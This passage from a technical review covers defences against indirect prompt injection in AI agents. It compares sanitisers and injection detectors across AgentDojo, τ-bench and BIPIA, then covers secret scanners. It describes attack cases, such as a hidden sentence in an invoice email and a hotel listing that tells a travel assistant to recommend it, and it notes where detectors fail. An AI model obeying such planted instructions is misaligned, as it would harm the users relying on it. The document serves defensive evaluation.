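A version of DataFilter trained without access to the user's request stopped every AgentDojo attack, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. DataFilter works poorly when the user's message is very long, so developers may have to extract the request from it first. Wang and colleagues estimate that the filter adds less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task.

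The table gives each system's results on AgentDojo, as its makers reported them.

| Sanitiser | Agent's model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandSans, extended version | GPT-4o | 34.7%, 3.5% | 46.9%, 63.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 54.5%, 0% | 64.3%, 72.0% |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o | 42.2%, 0.2% | 46.7%, 72.5% |

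The rows aren't directly comparable because Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of four wordings worked, while the other two rows cover a single wording. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt to a sanitiser succeed much more often.

The agents completed more tasks under attack because they could return to the user's request once the planted text was gone. Without an attack, a sanitiser can only lower performance, and DataFilter reduced the share of tasks completed from 81.4% to 79.4%. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt PromptArmor, whose code wasn't public, and found that their version lowered the share to 72.2% because it sometimes deleted harmless text. They had changed the prompt, so the original might do better.

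Das and colleagues report no significant loss for CommandSans. The extended version raised task completion from 69% to 77% with GPT-4o but lowered it from 79% to 74% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were only 97 tasks, so chance may explain part of both changes.

Deleting a planted instruction doesn't always stop the attack. In BIPIA's coding tasks, CommandSans deleted the planted instructions but left the malicious code that came with them, and the attacks succeeded almost as often as before.

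Other sanitisers decide what to delete by comparing the text with the user's request. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) presents SONAR, which scores how far each sentence supports or contradicts the request and the other sentences. SONAR deletes sentences that stray from the task, along with any closely related to them. It reduced attack success to nearly zero in the paper's tests.

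### What to do with a flag

Many filters only report that a text looks suspicious, and the operator has to choose what happens next. The main choices affect the invoice email as follows.

| Response | What the agent receives | If the flag is correct | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | An error or an empty result | No attack, but no due date either | The task fails for no reason |
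| Clean | The email without the suspect text | The agent can add the date | The agent can add the date unless the filter deleted it |
| Warn | The whole email and a warning | The agent may still obey the sentence | The agent can probably add the date |
| Stop | Nothing further | No attack, and the user must start again | The user must start again for no reason |
| Ask a person | The email, if the person approves it | The person can reject the email or remove the sentence | The task is delayed |

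Dropping and stopping are safest against the attack itself, but they can make an agent useless. In Das and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4o agent completed 69% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present. It completed only 7% when they added Sentinel, a detector that blocked the agent after any flag. Liu later tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it would have blocked only 3% of harmless tasks. The two studies may have given it different text to check. Blocking also lets an attacker disrupt the agent without controlling it, because an obvious attack planted in a shared document may keep the agent from reading that document.

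Removing planted instructions from an input usually preserves the most of the agent's work, and a filter can combine this with other responses. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), a language model reads the tool output first. If the model responds with a tool call, the filter treats the output as suspicious and either returns an error to the agent or asks the model to remove the parts that triggered the call.

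Asking a person for approval makes most sense before an action that is hard to undo, and only if false alarms are rare enough that people still read the requests. The request should show the suspect sentence in plain text, because the reviewer wouldn't see it in the original email if it was written in white.

An operator can measure how often a filter would interrupt work before letting it block anything. Pal and colleagues ran their filter in shadow mode, where it monitored real traffic without acting on its decisions. They expanded the list of what the agent may do to cover legitimate requests that their initial description had missed.

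### How open toolkits combine the stages

Developers can assemble these stages with an open-source toolkit instead of writing the connections themselves. Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, briefly compare several.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers use a language called Colang to write "rails" that intercept and redirect a conversation. A rail can call a rule, a classifier or a judge. This gives developers a lot of control over which checks run and in what order.

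LLM Guard has ready-made scanners for inputs and outputs. Its scanners for personal data, toxic language and prompt injection use trained classifiers, and others look for invisible characters or fixed patterns. An application can run several in sequence, and each returns a verdict, a risk score and the text, which it may have changed.

Guardrails AI is mainly for checking what a model writes. The developer specifies the format and permitted content of the output, and the toolkit can correct an output that fails the check or prompt the model again. To screen the invoice email, a developer would have to run a suitable check on the result of the email search.

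The same applies to the other two toolkits, because checking only the user's message and the final reply would miss the planted sentence. The developer should also find out which detector a toolkit loads by default, since a recent toolkit may contain an old detector.

ElephantBroker, Lupascu and Lupascu's own system, runs its cheapest checks first. Its safety rules apply fixed patterns, then compare meaning, and call a language model only if needed. Since nearly all tool outputs are harmless, this order saves money only if the cheap checks can approve outputs as well as reject them. An operator might, for instance, send the language-model judge only outputs with middling classifier scores, but the polite sentence in the invoice email could score too low to reach the judge. For an agent that can send email or money, it may be worth paying for the judge to check every output that contains a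 stranger's text.

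## Testing an injection detector on the agent's own traffic

Operators often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Mozilla.ai's comparison from November 2025, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, is the kind of evidence they use. It gave each detector an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

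PIGuard scored 0.86 on BIPIA's emails and 0.91 on its tables, and Mozilla.ai concluded that it detected indirect injections effectively. In October 2026 Liu tested PIGuard on the text that an agent's tools return. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's.

### What the benchmark score measured

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark that tests how easily language models obey planted instructions. It uses ordinary emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers to coding questions, with an attack inserted at the start, middle or end of each. Every text is combined with every suitable attack, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. Mozilla.ai's 11,250 attack emails were made from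 50 emails, each combined with 75 instructions in three positions.

BIPIA's tables contain the same 75 instructions as its emails, but some detectors did far worse on the tables. Sentinel had the highest F1 score on emails, at 0.87, and caught 82% of the attacks in them, but it caught only 2% of those in tables.

The harmless half of the test consisted of chat prompts from WildGuardMix and included no emails or tables, while every attack was inside an email or a table. A detector that flagged all emails and tables would therefore have had a perfect score. The test also couldn't measure how often a detector flags harmless emails, which is what the operator of an email assistant most needs to know.

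In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much classifiers gain from shortcuts of this kind. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets, many of which contained only attacks or only harmless text. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. When the training and test items came from the same datasets, a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin tested each dataset with a classifier trained only on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

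Another classifier could identify which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. A detector can therefore score well partly by recognising a text's source, which doesn't help it on text from a new source.

### Replaying the correct tool calls

Liu took the test material from two benchmarks that simulate agents at work. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 97 tasks, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks supply the correct tool calls for each task, so researchers can check an agent's work.

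These lists of calls also make it possible to test a detector without running an agent. Liu executed the correct calls in order, without a language model, and recorded each tool's output in the format an agent would receive. No one had planted any injections in the simulated accounts, so every output was harmless. Liu collected 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

To get injected outputs, Liu put AgentDojo's own attack texts in the places its designers had marked for them and ran the same calls again. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo wraps long text when it formats an output, so the search missed every output containing one common attack. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

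τ-bench has no attacks of its own. Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace might be able to write. For BIPIA, Liu compared emails, tables and coding answers with and without attacks, so a detector could not succeed just by telling emails from chat prompts.

The table gives Liu's results, in percentages, for all fifteen detectors, ordered by detection rate on AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags at least one of the task's harmless outputs. The last three columns give detection rates with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives on that benchmark.

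| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
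| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| TestSavant | 3.2 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 97.9 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
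| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 34.0 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

### False alarms and blocked tasks

Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other. Kendall's rank correlation between the two was 0.67, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and values close to 0 mean they are unrelated. An operator can therefore learn something about false alarms from an agent benchmark, even if its tools differ from those of the operator's own agent.

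A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on an agent's tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. Qualifire Sentinel did the reverse, flagging 18% of a mixture of README files, emails and web pages but less than 1% of tool outputs.

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues added a ProtectAI detector to a GPT-4o agent and stopped the agent whenever the detector flagged a tool output. The detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

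AgentDojo's figures show how quickly false alarms add up within a task. The 339 harmless outputs come from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. If PIGuard had an independent 29.5% chance of flagging each output, the share of tasks blocked would be:

1 − (1 − 0.295)^3.5 ≈ 71%

The measured share was 59.8%. It is lower mainly because false alarms cluster. A tool whose format triggers the detector once may trigger it several times in the same task, but those flags block only one task. Variation in task length also lowers the share.

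Detectors differ in how much their flags cluster within the same tasks. Prompt Guard 1, PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 each flagged about 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, but they would have blocked 54%, 60% and 69% of tasks respectively. An operator should therefore count blocked tasks instead of estimating them from the rate per output.

### Detection depends on the benchmark

Rankings by detection rate were much less consistent across benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, none of these correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. Prismor caught 72% of attacks on AgentDojo but 15% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20% on AgentDojo and 95% on τ-bench.

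At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of the attacks in AgentDojo but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. The 29.5% in the table comes from the separate clean replay. Raising the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs let almost every attack through. No threshold could separate the two groups well, because PIGuard gave some harmless outputs, such as the confirmation of a new password, scores as high as those of real attacks.

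Horizon-Labs' detector and Wolf Defender did best overall on the two agent benchmarks and raised very few false alarms. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 were also fairly consistent. On this evidence, any of the four would be a better detector to try first on an agent than PIGuard, although Wolf Defender caught only 3.5% of the attacks in BIPIA.

Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs used to measure performance. This favours the detectors, because an operator has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives. A 1% threshold also depends on very few outputs. The AgentDojo test had 585 harmless outputs, so only about six could score above the threshold. For the judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, a few high-scoring harmless outputs made the threshold so unstable that the 95% interval for the judge's detection rate ran from 27% to 75%.

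### What training data explains

Liu searched PIGuard's training data for text from the benchmarks and found 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, along with 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails. The main results used attacks from BIPIA's test half, none of which were in PIGuard's training data, so PIGuard had not memorised the attacks it caught. But the two halves contain similar attacks in the same kinds of text, so the test was still much like PIGuard's training. Using attacks from both halves raised its detection rate only from 95.1% to 97.9%.

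PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. When Liu planted these attacks in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Training on an attack's wording didn't visibly help once the surrounding text changed, but with only nine new attacks, a small benefit could easily go undetected.

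Horizon-Labs' training data included five public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in them. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrased attacks.

From this, Liu concludes that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data. The results for Horizon-Labs' detector and PIGuard fit this conclusion well, but some of the others don't. Sheltron, which was trained on inputs from agents, caught only 20% of AgentDojo's attacks. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, but its larger version caught 69%.

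The wording of the attacks may explain part of this. AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, as a user would in a direct injection, so a detector trained on chat prompts can recognise them. InjecAgent's attacks come in a plain version and an emphatic one, and in Wang and colleagues' tests Prompt Guard 2 stopped hardly any of the plain ones. Liu mixed the two versions, so Prompt Guard 2's 58% on τ-bench may come mostly from the emphatic attacks. An operator who saw only the combined figure could overestimate how well the detector handles plain attacks.

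### Telling the detector what it is reading

The format of the text a detector receives also matters. Removing field names from AgentDojo's outputs reduced PIGuard's false alarms, but ProtectAI v2 still caught only 13% of the attacks at the 1% threshold.

Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text. When Liu labelled tool outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. A wrong label in the harness could make a usable detector seem too inaccurate to use. But at the 1% threshold, the correct label also lowered the detection rate on AgentDojo from 30% to 20%.

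Sheltron can also take the user's request as input, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. Adding the request, which the detector hasn't learned to use, raised its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 4.4% to 69.7%.

### Attacks that most detectors miss

BIPIA sorts its attacks by goal. Some text attacks insert an unrelated task, some change how the model answers the user's question, and targeted attacks are meant to produce a specific malicious result. Its code attacks gather information or alter the user's system.

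Requests for an unrelated task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of them, but its training data included similar examples. Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that changed the answer and 88% of the targeted ones, but only 16% of the code attacks that would alter the user's system.

AgentDojo can't reveal most of these gaps, because all its attacks try to make the agent take an action. Suppose a user asks an AI travel assistant to recommend a hotel, and one hotel's listing contains an instruction to choose it. The assistant may call only the tools the user expected and still recommend that hotel because of the instruction. A detector's score on AgentDojo is little evidence that it would catch this kind of attack. If people will rely on an agent's answers, operators should test attacks on those answers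 as well as on its actions.

There are other reasons to expect different results in use. Both agent benchmarks return tidy records from invented accounts, while real web pages and documents are longer and messier. The study replayed only the correct calls, so it missed whatever an agent reads when it searches for the wrong thing. Liu chose where to plant the τ-bench attacks, and another place, such as a product review, might have favoured other detectors. All the attacks were fixed in advance. The study also left out commercial services available only through an API.

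### A second study with different test sets

Akinrele and Gowda found similar instability in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026). They trained several kinds of detector on the same small collection of prompts and tested them on three new sets. The first contrasted harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and the second contrasted injections with Li and Liu's harmless sentences, which contain words common in attacks. The third was a public injection benchmark of 3,986 prompts from the company Qualifire.

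A different detector had the highest macro-F1 on each set. A version of DeBERTa scored highest on the harmful requests. On the set with misleading harmless sentences, a simple model that counted words and pairs of words scored 0.81, ahead of DeBERTa at 0.73. On Qualifire's benchmark, the top detector combined sentence meanings with hand-written rules.

The choice of metric could also change which model ranks higher. On the misleading sentences, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, while the word-counting model caught 23%. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would prefer DeBERTa, despite its lower macro-F1.

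Akinrele and Gowda also tested the open-source toolkit LLM Guard, with ProtectAI v2 as its injection detector. On the misleading sentences, it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. On Qualifire's benchmark, it caught more attacks than the other detectors tested at both rates, but still only 33% at the 5% rate.

These tests used prompts instead of tool outputs, so an operator can't use them to predict how LLM Guard would perform in a particular agent. But ProtectAI v2 also did badly in Liu's tests on tool outputs, with a detection rate of 0.5% on AgentDojo. An operator whose toolkit loads this detector by default has good reason to try another.

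### When injected outputs are rare

When attacks are rare, most flags are false alarms, even from a detector much better than PIGuard. Suppose one tool output in 10,000 is injected, and a detector has Horizon-Labs' 82% detection rate with 1% false positives. Out of 10,000 outputs, it would catch 0.82 injected ones on average and flag about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 120 would be correct.

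In general, if a share p of outputs is injected, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, then:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

For half the flags in this example to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,000 harmless outputs. Small benchmarks can't show that a detector is this accurate. Horizon-Labs' detector flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but even if those outputs were independent, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.9% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is no higher than 0.008%, an operator would need to run the detector on about 37,000 harmless outputs and get no flags.

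Injections may be even rarer on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, that confirmed injections on 9,676 of them, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 1,500 false alarms for every injected page it caught.

This figure doesn't give the risk to a particular agent. The search looked for known phrases, so it would have missed attacks with unusual wording. The injected pages were on only 285 hosts, so most agents would never visit one, while an agent that regularly used one of those sites might find many. Someone who attracts attackers may receive injections by email at a much higher rate. The rate can also change quickly. In April 2026 Google reported that its scans of the same archive had found 32% more malicious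 injections in February than in the previous November.

The operator also has to decide what counts as an attack. Many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were attempts to keep AI systems from using a site's content or to identify automated visitors. Google also found pranks and requests from site owners for AI systems to add helpful context to a summary. Flagging these may be reasonable, but an operator who counts those flags as successes could get a high detection rate without learning whether the detector stops theft.

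Harmless pages that discuss prompt injection are especially likely to cause false alarms. When Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for keywords, fewer than half of the matches were real injections. Google found that most matches from a simple search were in research papers, educational posts and security articles. A detector that works well for an agent that books travel may therefore be unusable for one that reads security news.

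How much low precision matters depends on what happens after the filter flags something. If a person reviews each flag, reading about 120 reports to find one attack may be too much work. If the filter removes suspect sentences, the operator may care more about how many tasks still succeed. Allowing more false alarms can be worthwhile if a single missed attack could empty a bank account.

### A test procedure for operators

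An operator can adapt Liu's method to a real agent. Reading each candidate's documentation before collecting any data can rule out unsuitable detectors. The model card for *prompt guard oss small*, an open detector with about 140 million parameters, lists instructions planted in web pages, emails and tool outputs as outside its intended use. An operator who needs to screen those texts can drop it without testing it.

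The operator records harmless outputs by running typical tasks in a test account whose contents are known and saving every tool output exactly as the harness would send it to the detector. Each record should include the tool's name and the task. Outputs from real users are more varied, but they may contain private data or undiscovered attacks, so someone should check the flagged ones by hand before counting them as false alarms.

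The collection should include harmless text that gives instructions. A plumber might ask a customer to reply with a convenient time, and the agent may need that sentence. AgentDyn, an agent benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), emphasizes helpful instructions from third parties more than earlier tests do.

**Injected copies.** Next, the operator places published test attacks in fields that outsiders can write to, such as the body of an email or the description of a calendar event. The operator then runs the same tool calls again and compares the results with the earlier ones to see which outputs contain an attack. The tests should run in an isolated account, with no agent acting on the outputs. The attacks should include both polite and emphatic requests, and attempts to change the agent's answers as well as its actions.

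The operator chooses the threshold on one group of tasks and tests it unchanged on another. All outputs from a task should stay in the same group, because they often resemble one another. With 1,000 harmless outputs, a threshold set to flag 1% of them depends on only ten outputs, so several thousand would be better. If the false-positive rate is much higher in the second group, the threshold is too unstable to rely on.

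The results should include the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the share of harmless tasks with at least one flag. Reporting these separately for each tool can reveal a simple problem, such as a password tool whose confirmation always triggers the detector. The operator may be able to fix this by changing the format or correcting a source label, but should then repeat the whole test because the change may also affect detection.

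Replay can't show how an agent reacts when a filter withholds an output, such as whether it finds the information elsewhere or gives up. *WARD*, a 2026 paper on protecting web agents, therefore also measured how much performance agents lost on 802 test cases in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. *WARD* reports that, with a GPT-4o agent, an existing 8-billion-parameter guard had a false-positive rate of 13.1% and reduced performance by 7.9%. For the larger of the paper's own two guards, both figures were 0.25%. An operator can do a smaller version of this test by running the same harmless tasks with the detector on and off.

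If the detector's training data is public, the operator can search it for the test attacks and the ordinary text around them. An exact match is a warning, but finding none doesn't prove that the test is new to the detector. Private outputs recorded after the detector's release are safer test data, since its makers can't have trained it on them. Operators who train their own detector can use Fomin's method and keep at least one entire data source out of training.

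The operator should repeat the test after changing the detector, adding a tool or altering the format of a tool's output. Testing a new detector is cheap if it runs locally, because the operator can reuse saved outputs instead of calling the agent's model again.

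## How secret scanners recognise a credential and what they miss

Secret scanners look for leaked credentials, which injection detectors don't do. Developers wrote most of the open-source ones to search code repositories, but many can search any text, including an agent's tool outputs. A scanner first collects strings that might be credentials, then tries to discard the harmless ones. Zach Rice, who wrote the popular scanner Gitleaks, says in *Express YourCELf* that the second step is harder.

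### Fixed formats and nearby words

Many issuers give their credentials a recognisable format. For example, a long-term access key ID for Amazon Web Services (AWS) has 20 characters and starts with AKIA. A scanner can search for this format with a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which characters may appear and how many. The search is fast and works wherever the key appears. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) notes that such patterns still work on minified web code, in which a program has shortened variable names to save space.

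But pattern matching finds only the formats that someone has written a rule for, and some formats are too plain to identify on their own. Microsoft's Azure API Management service issues keys that are just 32 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). Many harmless file hashes look the same, so the scanner needs another clue, such as the name "subscriptionKey" next to the string.

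A keyword rule flags a string only if a word such as "password" or "secret" appears nearby. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested a scanner in which 12 of the 43 rules work this way. Such a rule might find a bank password after "password =" in a settings file but miss it in an email that says "use this to log in". Keyword rules can also flag documentation that shows where a password should go.

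### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters. A randomly generated key usually contains many different characters, few of them repeated often, so it tends to score higher than ordinary text of the same length. Shannon entropy is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string taken up by one character, and the sum covers each distinct character in the string. The result is in bits per character.

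Amazon publishes a dummy access key, AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, for use in documentation. Of its 20 characters, A appears three times, four letters (I, O, N and E) appear twice each, and nine other characters appear once each. Its entropy is therefore:

H = 0.15 log₂(1/0.15) + 4 × 0.10 log₂(1/0.10) + 9 × 0.05 log₂(1/0.05)

≈ 0.41 + 1.33 + 1.94 = 3.68 bits per character

A string of 20 different characters would score 4.32. Some scanners discard strings that score 3.5 or less, but this would not filter out the dummy key. Gitleaks excludes it more simply, by ignoring strings that contain "EXAMPLE".

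Entropy can't distinguish credentials from harmless random strings. Git, the version-control program, labels every saved change with a 40-character hexadecimal hash. The first change in Git's own history has the hash e83c5163316f89bfbde7d9ab23ca2e25604af290, which is public and gives access to nothing, yet it scores 3.91, higher than Amazon's key. A hexadecimal key of the same length would score about the same, so no entropy threshold can separate the two.

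In practice, scanners often mistake other strings for credentials. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the scanner TruffleHog on copies of public repositories from three hosting sites. Its rules for GitHub and GitLab credentials produced 72.4% of all hits, many of which were commit hashes or default settings. Reviewers checked 2,000 randomly chosen hits and judged fewer than 3.4% to be real leaks.

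Entropy checks also miss weak or short secrets. A string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n, so a threshold of 3.5 misses every password of 11 characters or fewer, even a random one. The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so the first 16 letters of the alphabet score 4.0 even when they are in order.

Rice's alternative, described in *Rare Not Random*, uses a language model's tokenizer, which keeps common words nearly whole but breaks a random string into many small pieces. The scanner can then flag strings with few characters per piece. In *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks*, Rice reports that this method found 98.6% of the secrets in CredData, a public collection of credentials from code, while entropy found 70.4%. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, notes that these figures are Rice's own. Rice's post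 gives no false-positive rates. A commit hash also breaks into many pieces, so the method probably won't distinguish it from a key.

Other statistics have the same weakness. *String Redaction Library* (Willison, 2026) describes a detector that examines features such as the ratio of vowels to consonants. It needs no list of credential formats, but it flags hashes as well as secrets.

### Checksums and paired credentials

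Some strings include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest. A scanner can repeat the calculation offline and discard a string that fails. The last digit of a credit card number is a checksum, and Gorijala recommends testing it before reporting a card number. GitHub's older access tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters, like a commit hash. In 2021 GitHub introduced tokens with a recognisable prefix and a checksum at the end, which makes false matches very unlikely. However, a checksum can't show whether a token still works, and passwords don't have one.

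A scanner can check a credential's internal structure in a similar way. A JSON Web Token, often used to keep someone logged in, has three parts that must decode correctly, and Gitleaks rejects strings that only resemble one. One of Mishra's tests understated its detection rate because the test tokens contained random characters. When Mishra gave the tokens a realistic structure, Gitleaks detected 90% of the test credentials, up from 80%.

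Other credentials work only in pairs. An AWS access key ID is useless without its secret access key, a 40-character string with no fixed prefix. Finding the two together makes it much more likely that both are real, and the ID helps the scanner identify the secret key. But a scanner that requires both will miss either one when it appears alone. An agent might read the ID in an email and the secret key in a file two steps later, and a filter that checks each tool output separately would not find the pair.

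### Live verification

The most direct way to find out whether a credential works is to try it, and Betterleaks, Rice's new scanner, can do this for many types. For a GitHub App token, it sends GitHub a request containing the token. It marks the token valid if GitHub accepts the request, invalid if GitHub refuses it, and unknown if it gets any other reply. For AWS, the scanner uses both halves of the credential to look up the account they belong to, so a successful reply also shows the operator whose credentials need replacing.

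Betterleaks can return three further results. "Revoked" means the issuer recognised the credential but no longer accepts it, and "error" means the check failed. "Needs validation" means the scanner did not check the credential but found enough evidence for a person to investigate.

Verification is very useful when most hits are false, because the operator can deal with the working credentials first. But Gorijala warns that each attempt leaves a record with the issuer and may set off an alarm. Security testers may not want to reveal their work this way. An operator might not mind the alarm, but verification also sends the credential across the network, which the filter may be meant to prevent. If the scanner misidentifies a string, it could send one company's secret to another. The credential may also belong to a stranger who never agreed to the test.

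Many secrets have no issuer that a scanner can check with, such as a password for an internal database or a private key found without any sign of which server accepts it. A scanner also shouldn't verify a bank password by logging in to the user's account. A filter that redacts only verified credentials will let all of these through. Verification can also report a working key as invalid, because some services accept a key only from certain network addresses. To protect an agent's secrets, it is therefore safer to redact likely credentials first and use verification only to decide which ones to investigate.

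### Gitleaks, TruffleHog, detect-secrets and Betterleaks

The main open scanners use different combinations of these methods.

| Scanner | How it finds candidates | How it narrows them down | Live verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | Patterns for over 150 types, some with keywords | Entropy and lists of exceptions | No |
| Betterleaks | Similar patterns, including in encoded text | Token efficiency, entropy and custom conditions | Yes, where a rule defines it |
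| TruffleHog | Detectors for over 800 types, some requiring a companion credential | Entropy and verification | Yes |
| detect-secrets | Patterns, keywords and entropy | A baseline file of known findings | For some types |

Gitleaks is still widely used, but its development has largely ended. According to dev.co, a directory of open-source projects, version 8.30.1 came out in March 2026 and Gitleaks will now receive only security patches. Operators will probably have to write their own rules for new types of credential.

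Rice started Betterleaks in February 2026 after losing full control of the Gitleaks repository and name. It accepts Gitleaks' commands and configuration files. Rice maintains it with three other people, and Aikido, the security company that employs Rice, sponsors it. The code is open source, so others could continue the project if Aikido withdrew. Betterleaks is a better first choice than Gitleaks for a new installation, although the evidence that it is more accurate comes from Rice.

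TruffleHog relies more on verification. Cankurt notes in *Gitleaks Alternatives* that it can also search cloud storage and workplace tools such as Jira, so it suits an operator who wants to find credentials before an agent does.

detect-secrets, from the review site Yelp, takes a different approach to old findings. The operator saves them in a baseline file, and the scanner then blocks only new ones. This works well for a coding agent that keeps editing the same repository. It is much less useful for an email assistant, because nearly everything the assistant reads is new.

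### The same credential in different surroundings

Developers usually test a rule on one or two sample credentials, often inside quotation marks. In September 2026 Mishra published a more thorough method, which generates credentials from each rule's own pattern and places them in settings files, web addresses, lists and other contexts. A rule that misses a string its own pattern allows is inconsistent, even if no company ever issued that string.

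The main scanner tested was the one in GitHub Autopilot, an open-source program that Mishra wrote. Mishra tested 24 of its rules, leaving out those that need a keyword, and generated 120 credentials per rule in each setting. Mishra recorded whether the scanner reported anything and which rule fired.

The correct rule fired at least 99.76% of the time in ten kinds of surrounding text. When the credential ended in one particular character, the rate fell to 52.33%. A backup entropy check caught another 23.2% but rated them medium severity, lower than the correct rule would have. The scanner missed the remaining 24.5% completely.

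The 52% is an average over the five rules whose formats allow that final character, so the other 19 rules were unaffected. All five used a common shorthand for the end of a word, which fails to detect the end after this character. Two of them, for keys from Google Cloud and the email service SendGrid, required an exact length, so they failed every time. The other three allowed the length to vary, so they usually matched the credential without its last character. A scanner that checked the shortened version would wrongly conclude that a working credential was invalid.

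Few real credentials end this way. If the last character is random, the scanner would miss about one SendGrid key in 64. Some JSON Web Tokens can't end in that character, because of how their signatures are encoded.

Mishra's first attempt at the test found no problem with any rule because Mishra had stored the credentials under the name "SECRET". The scanner's keyword rules therefore fired every time and hid the failures. An operator who repeats the test should use neutral names and check which rule fired.

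The repair changed how the five rules recognise the end of a credential. Mishra's first version fixed the original fault, but an additional test showed that two rules now failed in a situation they had previously handled correctly. The second version passed both tests and produced no new findings in 292,527 lines of real code.

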